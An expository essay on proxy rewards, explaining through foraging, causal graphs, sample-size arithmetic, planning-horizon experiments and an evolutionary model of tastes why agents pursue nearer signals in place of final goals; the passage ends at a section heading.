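# Proxy rewards as shortcuts: when learners and decision-makers can do without a full causal model

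## What is a proxy reward, and what would it replace?

A proxy reward is a signal that an agent pursues in place of the result that matters, because the two usually go together. The agent may be an animal, a person, an organisation or a computer program. An agent that wants a distant result could in principle trace every causal step towards it, but most agents pursue something nearer. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have all studied this practical puzzle, mostly in their own vocabularies.

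An animal that forages for fruit can eat whatever tastes sweet. Its evolutionary success depends on how many surviving offspring it leaves, and sweetness is linked to that by a causal chain: sugar gives the animal energy, energy keeps it alive through lean weeks, and surviving gives it more chances to breed. The animal doesn't need to know any of this. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, say taste works as a guide because animals can readily use the calories in sugar and because sweet things are rarely poisonous. The link exists partly because some plants concentrate sugar in the parts that animals eat, and the animals then scatter the seeds. But it doesn't always hold, since the ethylene glycol in antifreeze is both sweet and poisonous, and it accounts for a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

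In this example, offspring are the final goal, which is what ultimately counts for the designer, and sweetness is the proxy reward. The "designer" is whatever sets an agent's reward, which could be a person, an organisation or, figuratively, natural selection. *Information, evolution and utility*, by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), models evolution as if it chose an animal's likings to maximise reproductive success. For a doctor, the final goal might be a patient's survival, and for an engineer it might be a machine that does its intended task.

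The word "proxy" covers two different things. It can mean a simplified statement of what the designer wants. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mostly studies this kind, where the true utility depends on $n$ features of the world and the proxy depends on only $k < n$ of them. A proxy can also be a different variable, which an agent follows because it is correlated with the one that counts. Sweetness, for example, is correlated with having offspring but is not part of it.

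The difference shows up in the mathematics. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), $r^*$ stands for the designer's true preferences over outcomes and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy that the agent optimises instead, and the paper assumes

$$\hat{r} \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$$

where $\rho^*$ is the environment. In words: to someone who already knows what the designer wants, the proxy gives no further information about how the world works. That is a fair description of an engineer who writes down an imperfect list of wishes. It does not fit the forager. Selection favoured a liking for sugar because of facts about fruit, and on an island where most sweet berries were poisonous the same final goal would have gone with a different taste. Some causal knowledge about the environment is already packed into the forager's proxy, which is why the proxy can stand in for a causal model at all.

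### Policy, value and regret

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. "Eat the sweetest fruit within reach" is a policy. Reward is the signal the agent receives now, while value is the total reward it can expect from a situation onwards. A bare ridge on the way to an orchard gives the forager no reward but has high value. An agent that had the right value for every situation could choose well by looking only one step ahead.

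An observer of someone's choices often cannot tell reward from value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant would help by offering more vegetables in the first case and a healthier ice cream in the second. If it builds a proxy reward from such choices, it can easily mix reward with value and count a means to health as a pleasure in itself.

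Regret measures how much worse an agent does than the best policy would have done. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, write it as

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

the expected utility of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible foraging rule would leave 4.0 surviving offspring on average and the sweetest-fruit rule leaves 3.7. The regret is then 0.3 offspring. The choice of $U$ matters a good deal. A forager that always finds the sweetest fruit has no regret at all in units of sweetness, and only a count in units of the final goal reveals the loss.

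### Seeing a variable and setting it

To manage without the proxy, the forager would have to pursue offspring directly, and for that it would need to predict how each possible action changes the number of offspring. A causal model yields such predictions. It describes which variables affect which, and how strongly, and it also predicts what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. Richens and Everitt work with a common form, the causal Bayesian network. This is a graph in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without loops, together with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For a fruit that the forager eats, the graph might be

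$$\text{taste} \leftarrow \text{sugar} \rightarrow \text{energy} \rightarrow \text{survival} \rightarrow \text{offspring}$$

With initials for the first four variables ($L$ for survival) and $O$ for offspring, the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(S,T,E,L,O) = P(S)\,P(T \mid S)\,P(E \mid S)\,P(L \mid E)\,P(O \mid L)$$

Taste has an arrow coming in and none going out. Sugar produces the taste and, separately, the energy.

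The graph is useful when someone intervenes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example that seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not. A similar example uses fruit, again with invented numbers. Half the fruit on a hillside is sugary. Sugary fruit tastes sweet with probability 0.9 and gives useful energy with probability 0.8. For other fruit, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

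The forager bites into a fruit and finds it sweet. The chance that the fruit is sugary rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the chance of useful energy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Now an experimenter picks fruit at random and coats it with a calorie-free sweetener. Every coated fruit tastes sweet, but still only half of it is sugary, and the chance of useful energy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. In symbols:

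$$P(E \mid T = \text{sweet}) = 0.74 \qquad P(E \mid do(T = \text{sweet})) = 0.50$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, in which someone sets a variable's value from outside rather than just observing it. To calculate the intervention's effect, we delete the factor that normally determines the variable, here $P(T \mid S)$, fix the variable at its new value, and leave the other factors unchanged.

The forager cannot learn from observation alone which factor to delete. An alternative graph in which sweetness produced sugar, and sugar produced energy, would fit every frequency on the hillside equally well, and it would predict 0.74 for the coated fruit. The two graphs' predictions differ only after an intervention, so a causal model contains more than any record of what occurs together, however long.

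Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, draw a similar distinction. They consider a regulator with a goal $G$ who can act only on a metric $M$. The regulator can either select, keeping the cases where $M$ reaches some threshold and leaving them unchanged, or intervene and change the cases. A forager that picks the sweetest fruit from a bush is selecting, and needs only the correlation between taste and sugar. (Selection has problems too, because a high reading is partly luck.) Someone who manufactures sweetness is intervening, and the result then depends on which variable causes which.

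### Where a proxy sits

A proxy can be a cause of the final goal, an effect of a cause it shares with the goal, or an effect of the goal itself. If the goal is good health, walking is a cause, since regular walking tends to improve health. A phone's step count shares a cause with health, because walking raises the count and separately benefits the heart. A clean report from the doctor is an effect of good health.

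Raising a proxy changes the final goal only if the proxy is a step toward that goal. Raising a by-product or a later sign by some other route leaves the goal unchanged. For example, shaking a phone raises its step count without improving fitness. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier piece by Garrabrant, gives the example of someone who avoids the doctor because not hearing about illness is associated with being well. An interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) describes rat catchers who were paid for each rat's tail as proof that they had removed a rat from the sewers. People soon saw live rats without tails running around the city.

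Whether a proxy is a step toward the goal or a by-product depends on how precisely one describes it. Exercise is a step toward health, but an employer who pays staff to exercise will in practice pay for a reading on a device, which is a by-product of the exercise. Similarly, eating sugar is a step toward getting energy, while the sweet taste is only a sign that the step has occurred. Much confusion about whether a given proxy is "causal" comes from failing to distinguish the activity from its measurement.

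### Where a proxy comes from

The forager's liking for sweetness is a built-in proxy, meaning that a designer (here, natural selection) fixed it before the agent had any experience. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a study of twins, cites newborns' facial expressions and sucking responses as evidence that most young mammals, including humans, prefer sweetness from the start. Researchers generally believe that this preference draws infants to breast milk.

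A built-in reward can vary between people and over time. Reed and McDaniel point out that people differ widely in how much they like sweetness, that a few taste no sweetness in table sugar at all, and that the preference grows stronger when less glucose is available in the blood. The size of the reward therefore varies with the body's need for sugar.

Engineers also build in proxies when they give a program a reward function, though they need not write the function by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a common practice in which developers fit a neural network, a flexible statistical model, to records of which of two alternatives people chose, and then infer a reward function from the fitted model. This proxy is learned, but not by the agent that later trains on it, so it still comes from outside the agent.

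An agent can also learn a proxy from its own experience. A dog that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener has learned that the sound comes before food. People's taste for sweetness may be partly learned in a similar way. The review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* distinguishes the innate liking from a learned one that depends on exposure to sweet food and drink, though it presents the idea that a sweet diet leads to a general preference for sweetness only as a hypothesis.

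Finally, people deliberately adopt proxies as measures. Neth's examples are test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. He explains that the true value is often too complicated to measure, but people still have to make decisions. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) applies the same distinction between a proxy and an underlying goal to neuroscience and ecology as well as economics. Its term "proxy failure" has caught on for cases where pursuing the proxy leaves the underlying goal worse served than before.

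The origin of a proxy largely determines who can correct it. A school can drop a misleading test the next year, and a dog will stop running to the kitchen after enough tins turn out to be empty. But people can't decide to stop finding sugar pleasant, so if sweetness becomes a less reliable sign of nourishment, they have to work around their liking for it instead of replacing it.

### Leaving things out and getting them wrong

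An agent with a proxy usually has an incomplete picture of the world rather than a mistaken one. Samuelson and Swinkels mention carrots, whose benefits come through vitamin A and a long series of bodily effects. Someone who likes carrots and has never heard of vitamin A lacks some causal knowledge but believes nothing false. A liking also doesn't have to rest on a belief. People who know that a diet drink contains no sugar may still enjoy it.

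Levine's pizza-delivery drone, by contrast, has a friendly goal but a false belief. Its map labels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Beliefs about causes can also be false. In another example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a man eats caviar to become rich. He has noticed a real correlation between eating caviar and being rich, but has mistaken the effect for the cause.

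Missing detail may do no harm for years. A thermostat contains no description of the heating system, yet it keeps a room warm as long as the wiring stays the same. In Levine's example, someone connects its output to an air conditioner, and the thermostat then responds to every drop in temperature by cooling the room further. Even an agent that uses a causal model can tolerate some gaps. Richens and Everitt allow for approximate models that omit the arrows for weak effects, and they prove that when a causal model includes all the common causes, small errors in its probabilities need not cause more than small regret.

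Manheim and Garrabrant group "mistaken or missing" causal understanding together as sources of trouble for a regulator who intervenes, but the two need different remedies. An agent with a gap in its understanding can often avoid trouble by staying within the conditions where its proxy has worked so far. An agent with a false belief can't rely on this, because the belief may recommend the wrong action even in ordinary conditions. The caviar eater, for example, will keep losing money until he changes his mind.

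The forager's ignorance seems harmless. It eats what tastes sweet without modeling how sugar provides energy or how energy helps it survive. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the forager saves by not tracing that causal chain, and on how many offspring it could lose if sweet food turns out not to be nourishing.

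## What does it cost to trace the full causal chain?

A forager that pursued offspring directly, instead of following its liking for sugar, would have to find out which variables affect which, estimate how much each action changes its number of offspring, and work out a plan from those estimates. Each task becomes demanding for a different reason, and an agent may have the resources for one but not another.

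### Finding the graph

With three variables there are three pairs, and each pair can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 drawings. Two of them are loops, which a causal graph does not allow, so 25 remain. MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives a formula for the number $a_n$ of loop-free graphs on $n$ variables, starting from $a_0 = 1$:

$$a_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{k-1}\binom{n}{k}2^{k(n-k)}a_{n-k}$$

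Each term counts the ways to choose $k$ variables that have no causes in the graph, include or omit an arrow from each of them to each of the other $n-k$, and arrange those $n-k$ in one of $a_{n-k}$ ways. The alternating signs correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

The forager's chain has five variables, counting taste, so 29,281 graphs are possible. For ten variables, OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 4,175,098,976,430,598,143. A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to go through them. If no variable has more than three direct causes, there are fewer graphs to check, but the same computer would still need about a year for ten variables, based on the count in OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs)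 on n labeled nodes* (2026).

| Variables | All loop-free graphs | At most three direct causes per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 26,566 |
| 7 | 1,138,779,265 | 435,055,552 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

How hard a search is depends on whether some method can avoid checking most of the candidates, not just on how many there are. A child can put a shuffled pack of cards in order, even though that means finding one arrangement among roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷.

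Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to find the simplest network that exactly reproduces the probabilities with which the variables occur together, where "simplest" means having the fewest numbers in its probability tables. If a method solved every instance of this problem in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the number of variables, it could also be used to solve many well-known problems that quickly. Nobody has found such a method for those problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

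The learning problem is NP-hard even when the learner has so much data that it effectively knows the true probabilities. It stays NP-hard if the learner also has an "oracle" that answers, without adding to the computing time, whether two variables are independent once the values of some others are known. Limiting the learner to networks with at most three direct causes per variable doesn't remove the difficulty either. To prove this, Chickering and colleagues start from a puzzle already known to be hard, removing as few arrows as possible from a graph so that no loop remains. They turn each instance of the puzzle into a learning problem whose solution would also solve the puzzle.

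This is a worst-case result. Some networks are very hard to find, but the forager's may not be one of them. Chickering and colleagues also describe easier cases, though they doubt that the conditions for these hold in most real settings. If some loop-free graph over the observed variables matches every dependence and independence in the data, and the learner knows a limit on the number of direct causes, a manageable number of independence tests will find that graph. Knowing a correct ordering of the variables, with causes before effects, can also make the search manageable.

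Even a successful search would leave the forager with five possible graphs, each with a different variable in the chain as the starting point and all arrows leading away from it. Only interventions can tell these graphs apart. Unobserved variables cause further trouble. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades. Talent may explain both, so a struggling student should not conclude that less work would help. Finding out would take an experiment, which requires trials.

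### Learning from rare outcomes

Even with the correct graph, the forager would still have to estimate nine separate probabilities if each of the five variables has two possible values. The last link, from survival to offspring, is the hardest to estimate because births are so few.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, asks why an animal doesn't just watch which choices bring it more offspring. In his model, an individual chooses repeatedly between two gambles whose odds it doesn't know at first. Each choice yields some consumption, which determines how fast offspring arrive on average. Although selection depends on offspring, one individual has only a handful, so a lucky birth after a bad choice can easily mislead an individual that learns from them. An individual that judges the gambles by consumption can observe it after every choice, and makes fewer such mistakes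 or none. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, adds that a simple rule of thumb is then enough for the best possible result, without any beliefs about probabilities.

Animals seem able to learn from food in this way. Robson cites an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two options that yielded food with unknown probabilities. The birds gave up some immediate food to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

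A rough calculation gives the size of the problem with offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random human sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. Suppose, then, that one option has a success rate of 2% per trial and another has 3%. An agent wants to tell them apart by the usual standards of a scientific test, with at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of trials it needs for each option is approximately

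$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

which comes to about 3,800. If the agent instead watches a nearer signal that occurs 50% of the time under one option and 60% under the other, about 385 trials of each are enough. At one trial a day, testing a single option takes more than ten years in the first case and a little over one year in the second.

The nearer signal needs fewer trials because the gap between its two rates is ten times wider. The formula squares the gap, which alone would cut the number of trials a hundredfold, but a signal that occurs about half the time is also noisier, which raises the number tenfold. Nearness alone would not reduce the number, since a nearer signal that moved only from 50% to 51% would need about 39,000 trials, far more than counting births.

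Nearer signals do have an advantage when an option affects the final outcome through them, because the effect weakens with each uncertain link in the chain. Suppose a better feeding ground raises the chance of a good meal from 50% to 60%, and one good meal in 25 leads to final success. The final success rate then rises only from 2% to 2.4%, and an agent that counted final successes would need about 21,000 trials per option to notice the difference.

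This assumes that a good meal is worth the same at both grounds. If the food at the second ground is less nourishing, so that only 3% of good meals there lead to success, the final rate is 1.8%, against 2% at the first. After 385 trials the agent will probably pick the second ground wrongly, and counting more meals will only make it more confident. So the nearer signal usefully saves trials only if it tracks the goal, and checking that requires data on final outcomes, which the agent can't get by counting meals. For the forager, selection acting on a great many ancestors did this checking. Robson writes that a suitable built-in utility function in effect replaces a single individual's experience with that of a large number of individuals.

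### Working out a plan

An agent with a correct graph and good estimates still has to choose its actions. Ten options at each of ten steps make 10¹⁰ possible sequences. A computer that evaluates a million sequences a second would finish in under three hours, but with twenty steps it would need about three million years.

That overstates the work when many routes lead to the same few situations, because a planner can work out the value of each situation once and reuse it. Chess has far too many positions for this. Robson uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an analogy. Such a program can search every combination for only a small number of moves ahead, which isn't far enough to reach checkmate, so it aims for positions that score well based on the pieces left and a summary of how they are arranged. The scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, in which case they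 reflect what each piece contributes to the chance of winning.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that a shorter search can lead to better decisions when an agent has learned its model from limited data. Their planner multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives it a planning horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at 0.99 and two at 0.5. They used a discount factor of 0.99 to evaluate every agent but let the agents plan with a lower one.

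For the main experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten situations, with random probabilities. The agent received 5, 10, 20 or 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long, and used them to estimate the probabilities and rewards. It then computed the exact best policy for its estimated problem at each planning discount, and the researchers measured how well each policy did in the true problem.

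The loss was a U-shaped function of the planning discount. Agents that considered only the immediate reward did badly, those that looked somewhat further ahead did better, and those that planned with the true discount did worse again. The best planning discount averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, which means looking two or three steps ahead instead of a hundred. It rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every problem.

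Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a learner treats accidents of its data as regularities. If the rewards are fixed, the set of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ it contains only one policy, ties aside, which takes the highest immediate reward in each situation. The set can only grow as $\gamma$ rises, and for large enough $\gamma$ it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of situations. In the random problems, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A far-sighted planner therefore chooses from many policies, some of which will look excellent only because of chance patterns in the few observations. A short-sighted planner is less exposed to this error because it chooses from fewer policies.

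They also proved an upper limit on the loss:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the true discount, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $n$ the number of observations of each action in each situation, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies in the list, and $\delta$ the small probability that the limit fails. The left-hand term limits the loss from short-sightedness and vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches the true discount. The right-hand term limits the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as data accumulate. The limit is a very loose guide to actual losses, so the case for short horizons rests on the experiments. With a true discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.6, the left-hand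 term alone allows a loss of 97.5 out of a possible 100, while the losses in the plotted example are around 5 or less.

Those experiments probably make short horizons look better than they are. Each action sends the agent at random to one of half the possible situations, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps. An agent that planned only three steps ahead would never set out across a long barren stretch to reach food. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied planners with accurate models and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon.

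Limited computing time can have the same effect as limited data. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, the agent had an accurate simulator of a standard test problem called RockSample, but the problem was too large to solve exactly, so the agent sampled possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples, a moderate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that sets its horizon separately for each situation, according to how much error its model accumulates there. This agent learned more efficiently than the comparison agents, which included some with models and some without.

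These experiments shortened the planning horizon but left the rewards unchanged, rather than replacing the final goal with a proxy, so they bear on proxies only indirectly. An agent that plans three steps ahead needs some reward within those three steps to choose between actions. If the only reward is a birth many months away, it has no basis for choosing, but rewarding it for finding food provides one.

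### The best program for the machine

If no real agent can plan perfectly, it is not much use to mark each one down for missing the best conceivable action. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that takes the agent's limits into account. A perfectly rational agent follows

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

the best of all possible mappings from what the agent has observed to what it does, where $V$ is the average result over the environments $\mathbf{E}$. There may be no machine that can carry this mapping out. A chess program that always worked out the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose on time. A bounded-optimal agent runs

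$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $M$ is the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that it can run. This compares whole programs, including their delays and mistakes. Regret, as defined earlier, compares an agent with the best policy of all, whereas bounded optimality asks only whether the same machine could have done better with different software.

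Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a mail sorter that must read each address and send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. It might have three rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline, the best program is the single most rewarding rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is six seconds, that is the 0.5 rule, and a sorter using the 0.7 rule would jam. If the deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the 0.7 rule alone meets it only 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average. Running the three rules from fastest to slowest earns an average of 0.25, even though the slowest never finishes.

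By this standard, a forager that follows its sense of taste might be doing as well as its brain allows, even if it sometimes eats a poisonous berry. But a machine with time and data to spare may do better with a causal model. The best program can also be extremely hard to find, since eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. So even when following a proxy saves an agent effort, the agent's designer may have had to do a great deal of searching first.

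### Which of these costs can an agent avoid?

A single decision rarely needs the whole causal graph, so the figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs makes proxies look more necessary than they are. A forager choosing between two bushes only needs to know about those two. Lange and Kording argue that people manage with incomplete models that are good enough to act on, and that most everyday events have one or a few causes worth naming. We can explain why a vase broke by saying that the cat knocked it off the shelf, without describing the physics of fracture. People also learn by intervening, which is much easier than working out causes from observation, and they use order in time as a clue. Knowing the order of ten variables cuts the number of possible graphs to 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, and a learner can then look for each variable's causes separately among the earlier ones.

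However, a smaller graph does not reduce the 3,800 trials needed. A forager trying to find out only which of two bushes leads to more offspring has almost no structure to learn, but it would still die long before it succeeded.

Learners can get the missing trials from other people. Lange and Kording point to learning by demonstration and by explanation. A child who hears that the water in a certain pond makes people ill benefits from the illnesses of people it never met. Robson finds the same advantage in built-in utilities, so proxies are not the only way to use many people's experience. But somebody must have collected the knowledge and passed it on correctly, and for some subjects there is too much to pass on. Samuelson and Swinkels guess that a summary of what is known about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.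 They don't test this, and where the food supply has changed a lot, the summary may well be the better guide.

Faster computers mainly help with planning, and less than one might expect. With ten options per step, a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. The extra steps help when the agent knows the rules exactly, as in chess. But the results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that planning further ahead can make decisions worse when the agent has learned its model from only a few observations. Faster computers also can't make births more frequent, so they would do little for an animal without language, whose few offspring arrive long after the choices that led to them.

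## Why would evolution reward the steps and not only the final goal?

One animal sees too few births to learn from them which foods are good for it, but selection can pass on the results of many earlier lives. Real animals like food for its own sake, though in principle an animal could want only offspring and be born with sound beliefs about how food leads to them. Samuelson and Swinkels built a small model to find out when liking a step such as eating is useful. They conclude that an animal with perfect beliefs would do best by caring only about the final goal, and that liking the steps toward it helps because beliefs are faulty.

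### One choice and one rule

The agent in the model decides once whether to accept an option, such as food that is risky to reach. It survives long enough to reproduce, which counts as success, with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. If they never changed, selection could simply reward whichever act was better.

The agent cannot see $p$ and $q$, but it gets a noisy signal about each, $s_p$ and $s_q$, which might reflect a jealous rival near the food or the start of a drought. A rule $\varphi$ turns each signal into a believed probability, which always rises with the signal. Crucially, the agent must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is reliable and the other nearly worthless. A perfect reasoner would give the less reliable signal less weight. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic,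 but they argue that any animal's rules must be coarse compared with the range of situations it meets.

Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting adds a utility $y$ whatever happens afterwards. If $y = 0$, the agent eats only because it believes that eating helps it to reproduce. A positive $y$ is a liking for the act itself, and a negative $y$ is a distaste. Write $\delta = \varphi(s_p) - \varphi(s_q)$ for the advantage that the agent believes accepting has, and $\Delta = p - q$ for the true advantage. The agent accepts whenever

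$$y + \delta > 0$$

### The error that counts

Which $y$ gives the highest chance of success? An agent that always rejected would succeed with the average value of $q$. Accepting adds the true advantage on every occasion where $\delta$ exceeds $-y$, so the overall chance is

$$S(y) = \mathbb{E}[q] + \int_{-y}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = t]\, f(t)\, dt$$

where $f(t)$ describes how often the believed advantage equals $t$. A slightly larger $y$ lowers the bottom limit of the integral and changes nothing else:

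$$S'(y) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y]\, f(-y)$$

At the best $y$ this slope is zero, which gives Proposition 1 of the paper:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The agent should be indifferent exactly where a perfect reasoner, going by the same $\delta$, would be. So $y = 0$ is best only if options that look equally good to the agent really are equally good on average. (The paper assumes that the true advantage doesn't fall, on average, as the believed advantage rises. This ensures that $S$ has a single peak.)

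A slightly stronger taste for food changes an animal's choice only when it was nearly indifferent between eating and going without, so its errors in other decisions don't affect which taste is best. Suppose, with invented figures, that when food looks better than going without by $\delta$, its true advantage averages $0.1 + 0.5\,\delta$. Food that looks 0.4 better is then really 0.3 better on average. If most food looks about that good, the animal usually overrates food, and correcting its average error would require a distaste of 0.1. But the average true advantage reaches zero only when the animal believes it to be −0.2, so the best taste is a liking of 0.2, which makes the animal indifferent at exactly that point.

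In general, if the true advantage is $a + b\,\delta$ with $a$ and $b$ positive, the best taste is $a/b$. The taste tends to be strong when the act is valuable (large $a$) or when the agent's beliefs about it are uninformative (small $b$). With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$ the taste is 2, and since believed probabilities differ by at most 1, no belief can outweigh it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should do so for longer.

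An agent may not need to like an essential act. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship as well. Conversely, an agent can be right on average about both options and still need a correction. In one of the paper's examples, $q$ is always 1/4, but the agent's signal about it falls anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The agent sees $p$ exactly, and $p$ also averages 1/4 but is usually small and occasionally large. The two options can look equal only when $p$ is below 1/2, which excludes its high values. When they do look equal, $p$ averages about 0.18, which is below $q$, so rejecting is better and a mild distaste improves the agent's choices.

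### How much a taste can repair

In the paper's second example, $p$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of $q$ is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value, so $\varphi(s) = s$.

When the believed advantage is $t$, the average of $p$ is $(1+t)/2$. Subtracting 1/3 gives

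$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = t] = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

When the options look equal, accepting is therefore better by 1/6. The expression is zero at $t = -1/3$, and the best taste is $y = 1/3$.

Samuelson and Swinkels stop there, but we can calculate the value of the taste with a few more integrals. In the table, a "wrong refusal" means that the agent rejects although $p$ is above 1/3, and a "wrong acceptance" means that it accepts although $p$ is below 1/3.

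| Agent | Chance of success | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taste for the act ($y = 0$) | 0.500 | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Taste that corrects the average error ($y = 1/6$) | 0.519 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Best taste ($y = 1/3$) | 0.525 | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Taste strong enough to accept everything ($y = 1$) | 0.500 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Full knowledge of $q$ | 0.556 | 0% | 0% |

The agent loses 0.056, or 9/162, because of its faulty beliefs. The best taste recovers 4/162, or four ninths of the loss. It can't recover the rest because the noise about $q$ still influences the agent on every occasion. A taste that is too strong loses all of that gain.

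Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, analyse the same kind of balance in a later model, where a person with limited reasoning develops a preference for one of two actions. A stronger preference makes errors of omission rarer and errors of commission more common, and the best-adapted preference balances the two. In the table, the best taste triples the wrong acceptances but is still worthwhile because it prevents a larger number of harmful refusals.

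An agent that cared only about success and kept to a single rule would not benefit from better beliefs. With $y = 0$ it accepts when $\varphi(s_p) > \varphi(s_q)$, which for any increasing rule happens exactly when $s_p > s_q$, so every such rule produces the same choices. An agent with a suitable rule might happen to need no taste at $q = 1/3$, but the same rule would fail at other values of $q$. For the agent that takes signals at face value, the best taste is $1 - 2q$, which is zero at $q = 1/2$ and becomes a distaste of 0.6 at $q = 0.8$.

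### Tuning a taste and installing knowledge

Selection could do better by giving the agent full knowledge of $q$, but Samuelson and Swinkels think it usually can't, because of how it searches. A taste is one number, and small changes to it raise success immediately. In the example, a taste of only 0.1 raises success to about 0.514, which achieves more than half the gain from the best taste. Mutations that make an animal like steak slightly more or less are enough to reach the best taste.

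Knowledge of nutrition would also have to arise by trial and error, but over far more dimensions, because a brain would need to represent nutrients, their effects on the body and how those effects influence reproduction. Some built-in knowledge seems possible, since people appear to be born with a basic grasp of grammar, but basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages. Larger brains also have drawbacks. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the energy the human brain uses, the danger infants' large heads pose in childbirth, and the length of human childhood.

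An animal can't always learn what it needs to know from experience. Many years of plenty are weak evidence about whether next year will bring a famine, whereas two years of changed migration are good evidence about where the herds will go next. The animal would have to know in advance to revise its beliefs slowly about famine and quickly about herds. A strong appetite avoids this problem because it keeps the animal eating even when it has concluded that food is plentiful.

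A person's tastes can therefore reflect information she doesn't have. Some pregnant women develop a distaste for foods containing toxins that can cross the placenta, and researchers worked out the reason only recently. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that a person whose gut feeling disagrees with her reasoning should treat the feeling as evidence, then ask how much conditions have changed since it evolved.

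### Temptation as part of the design

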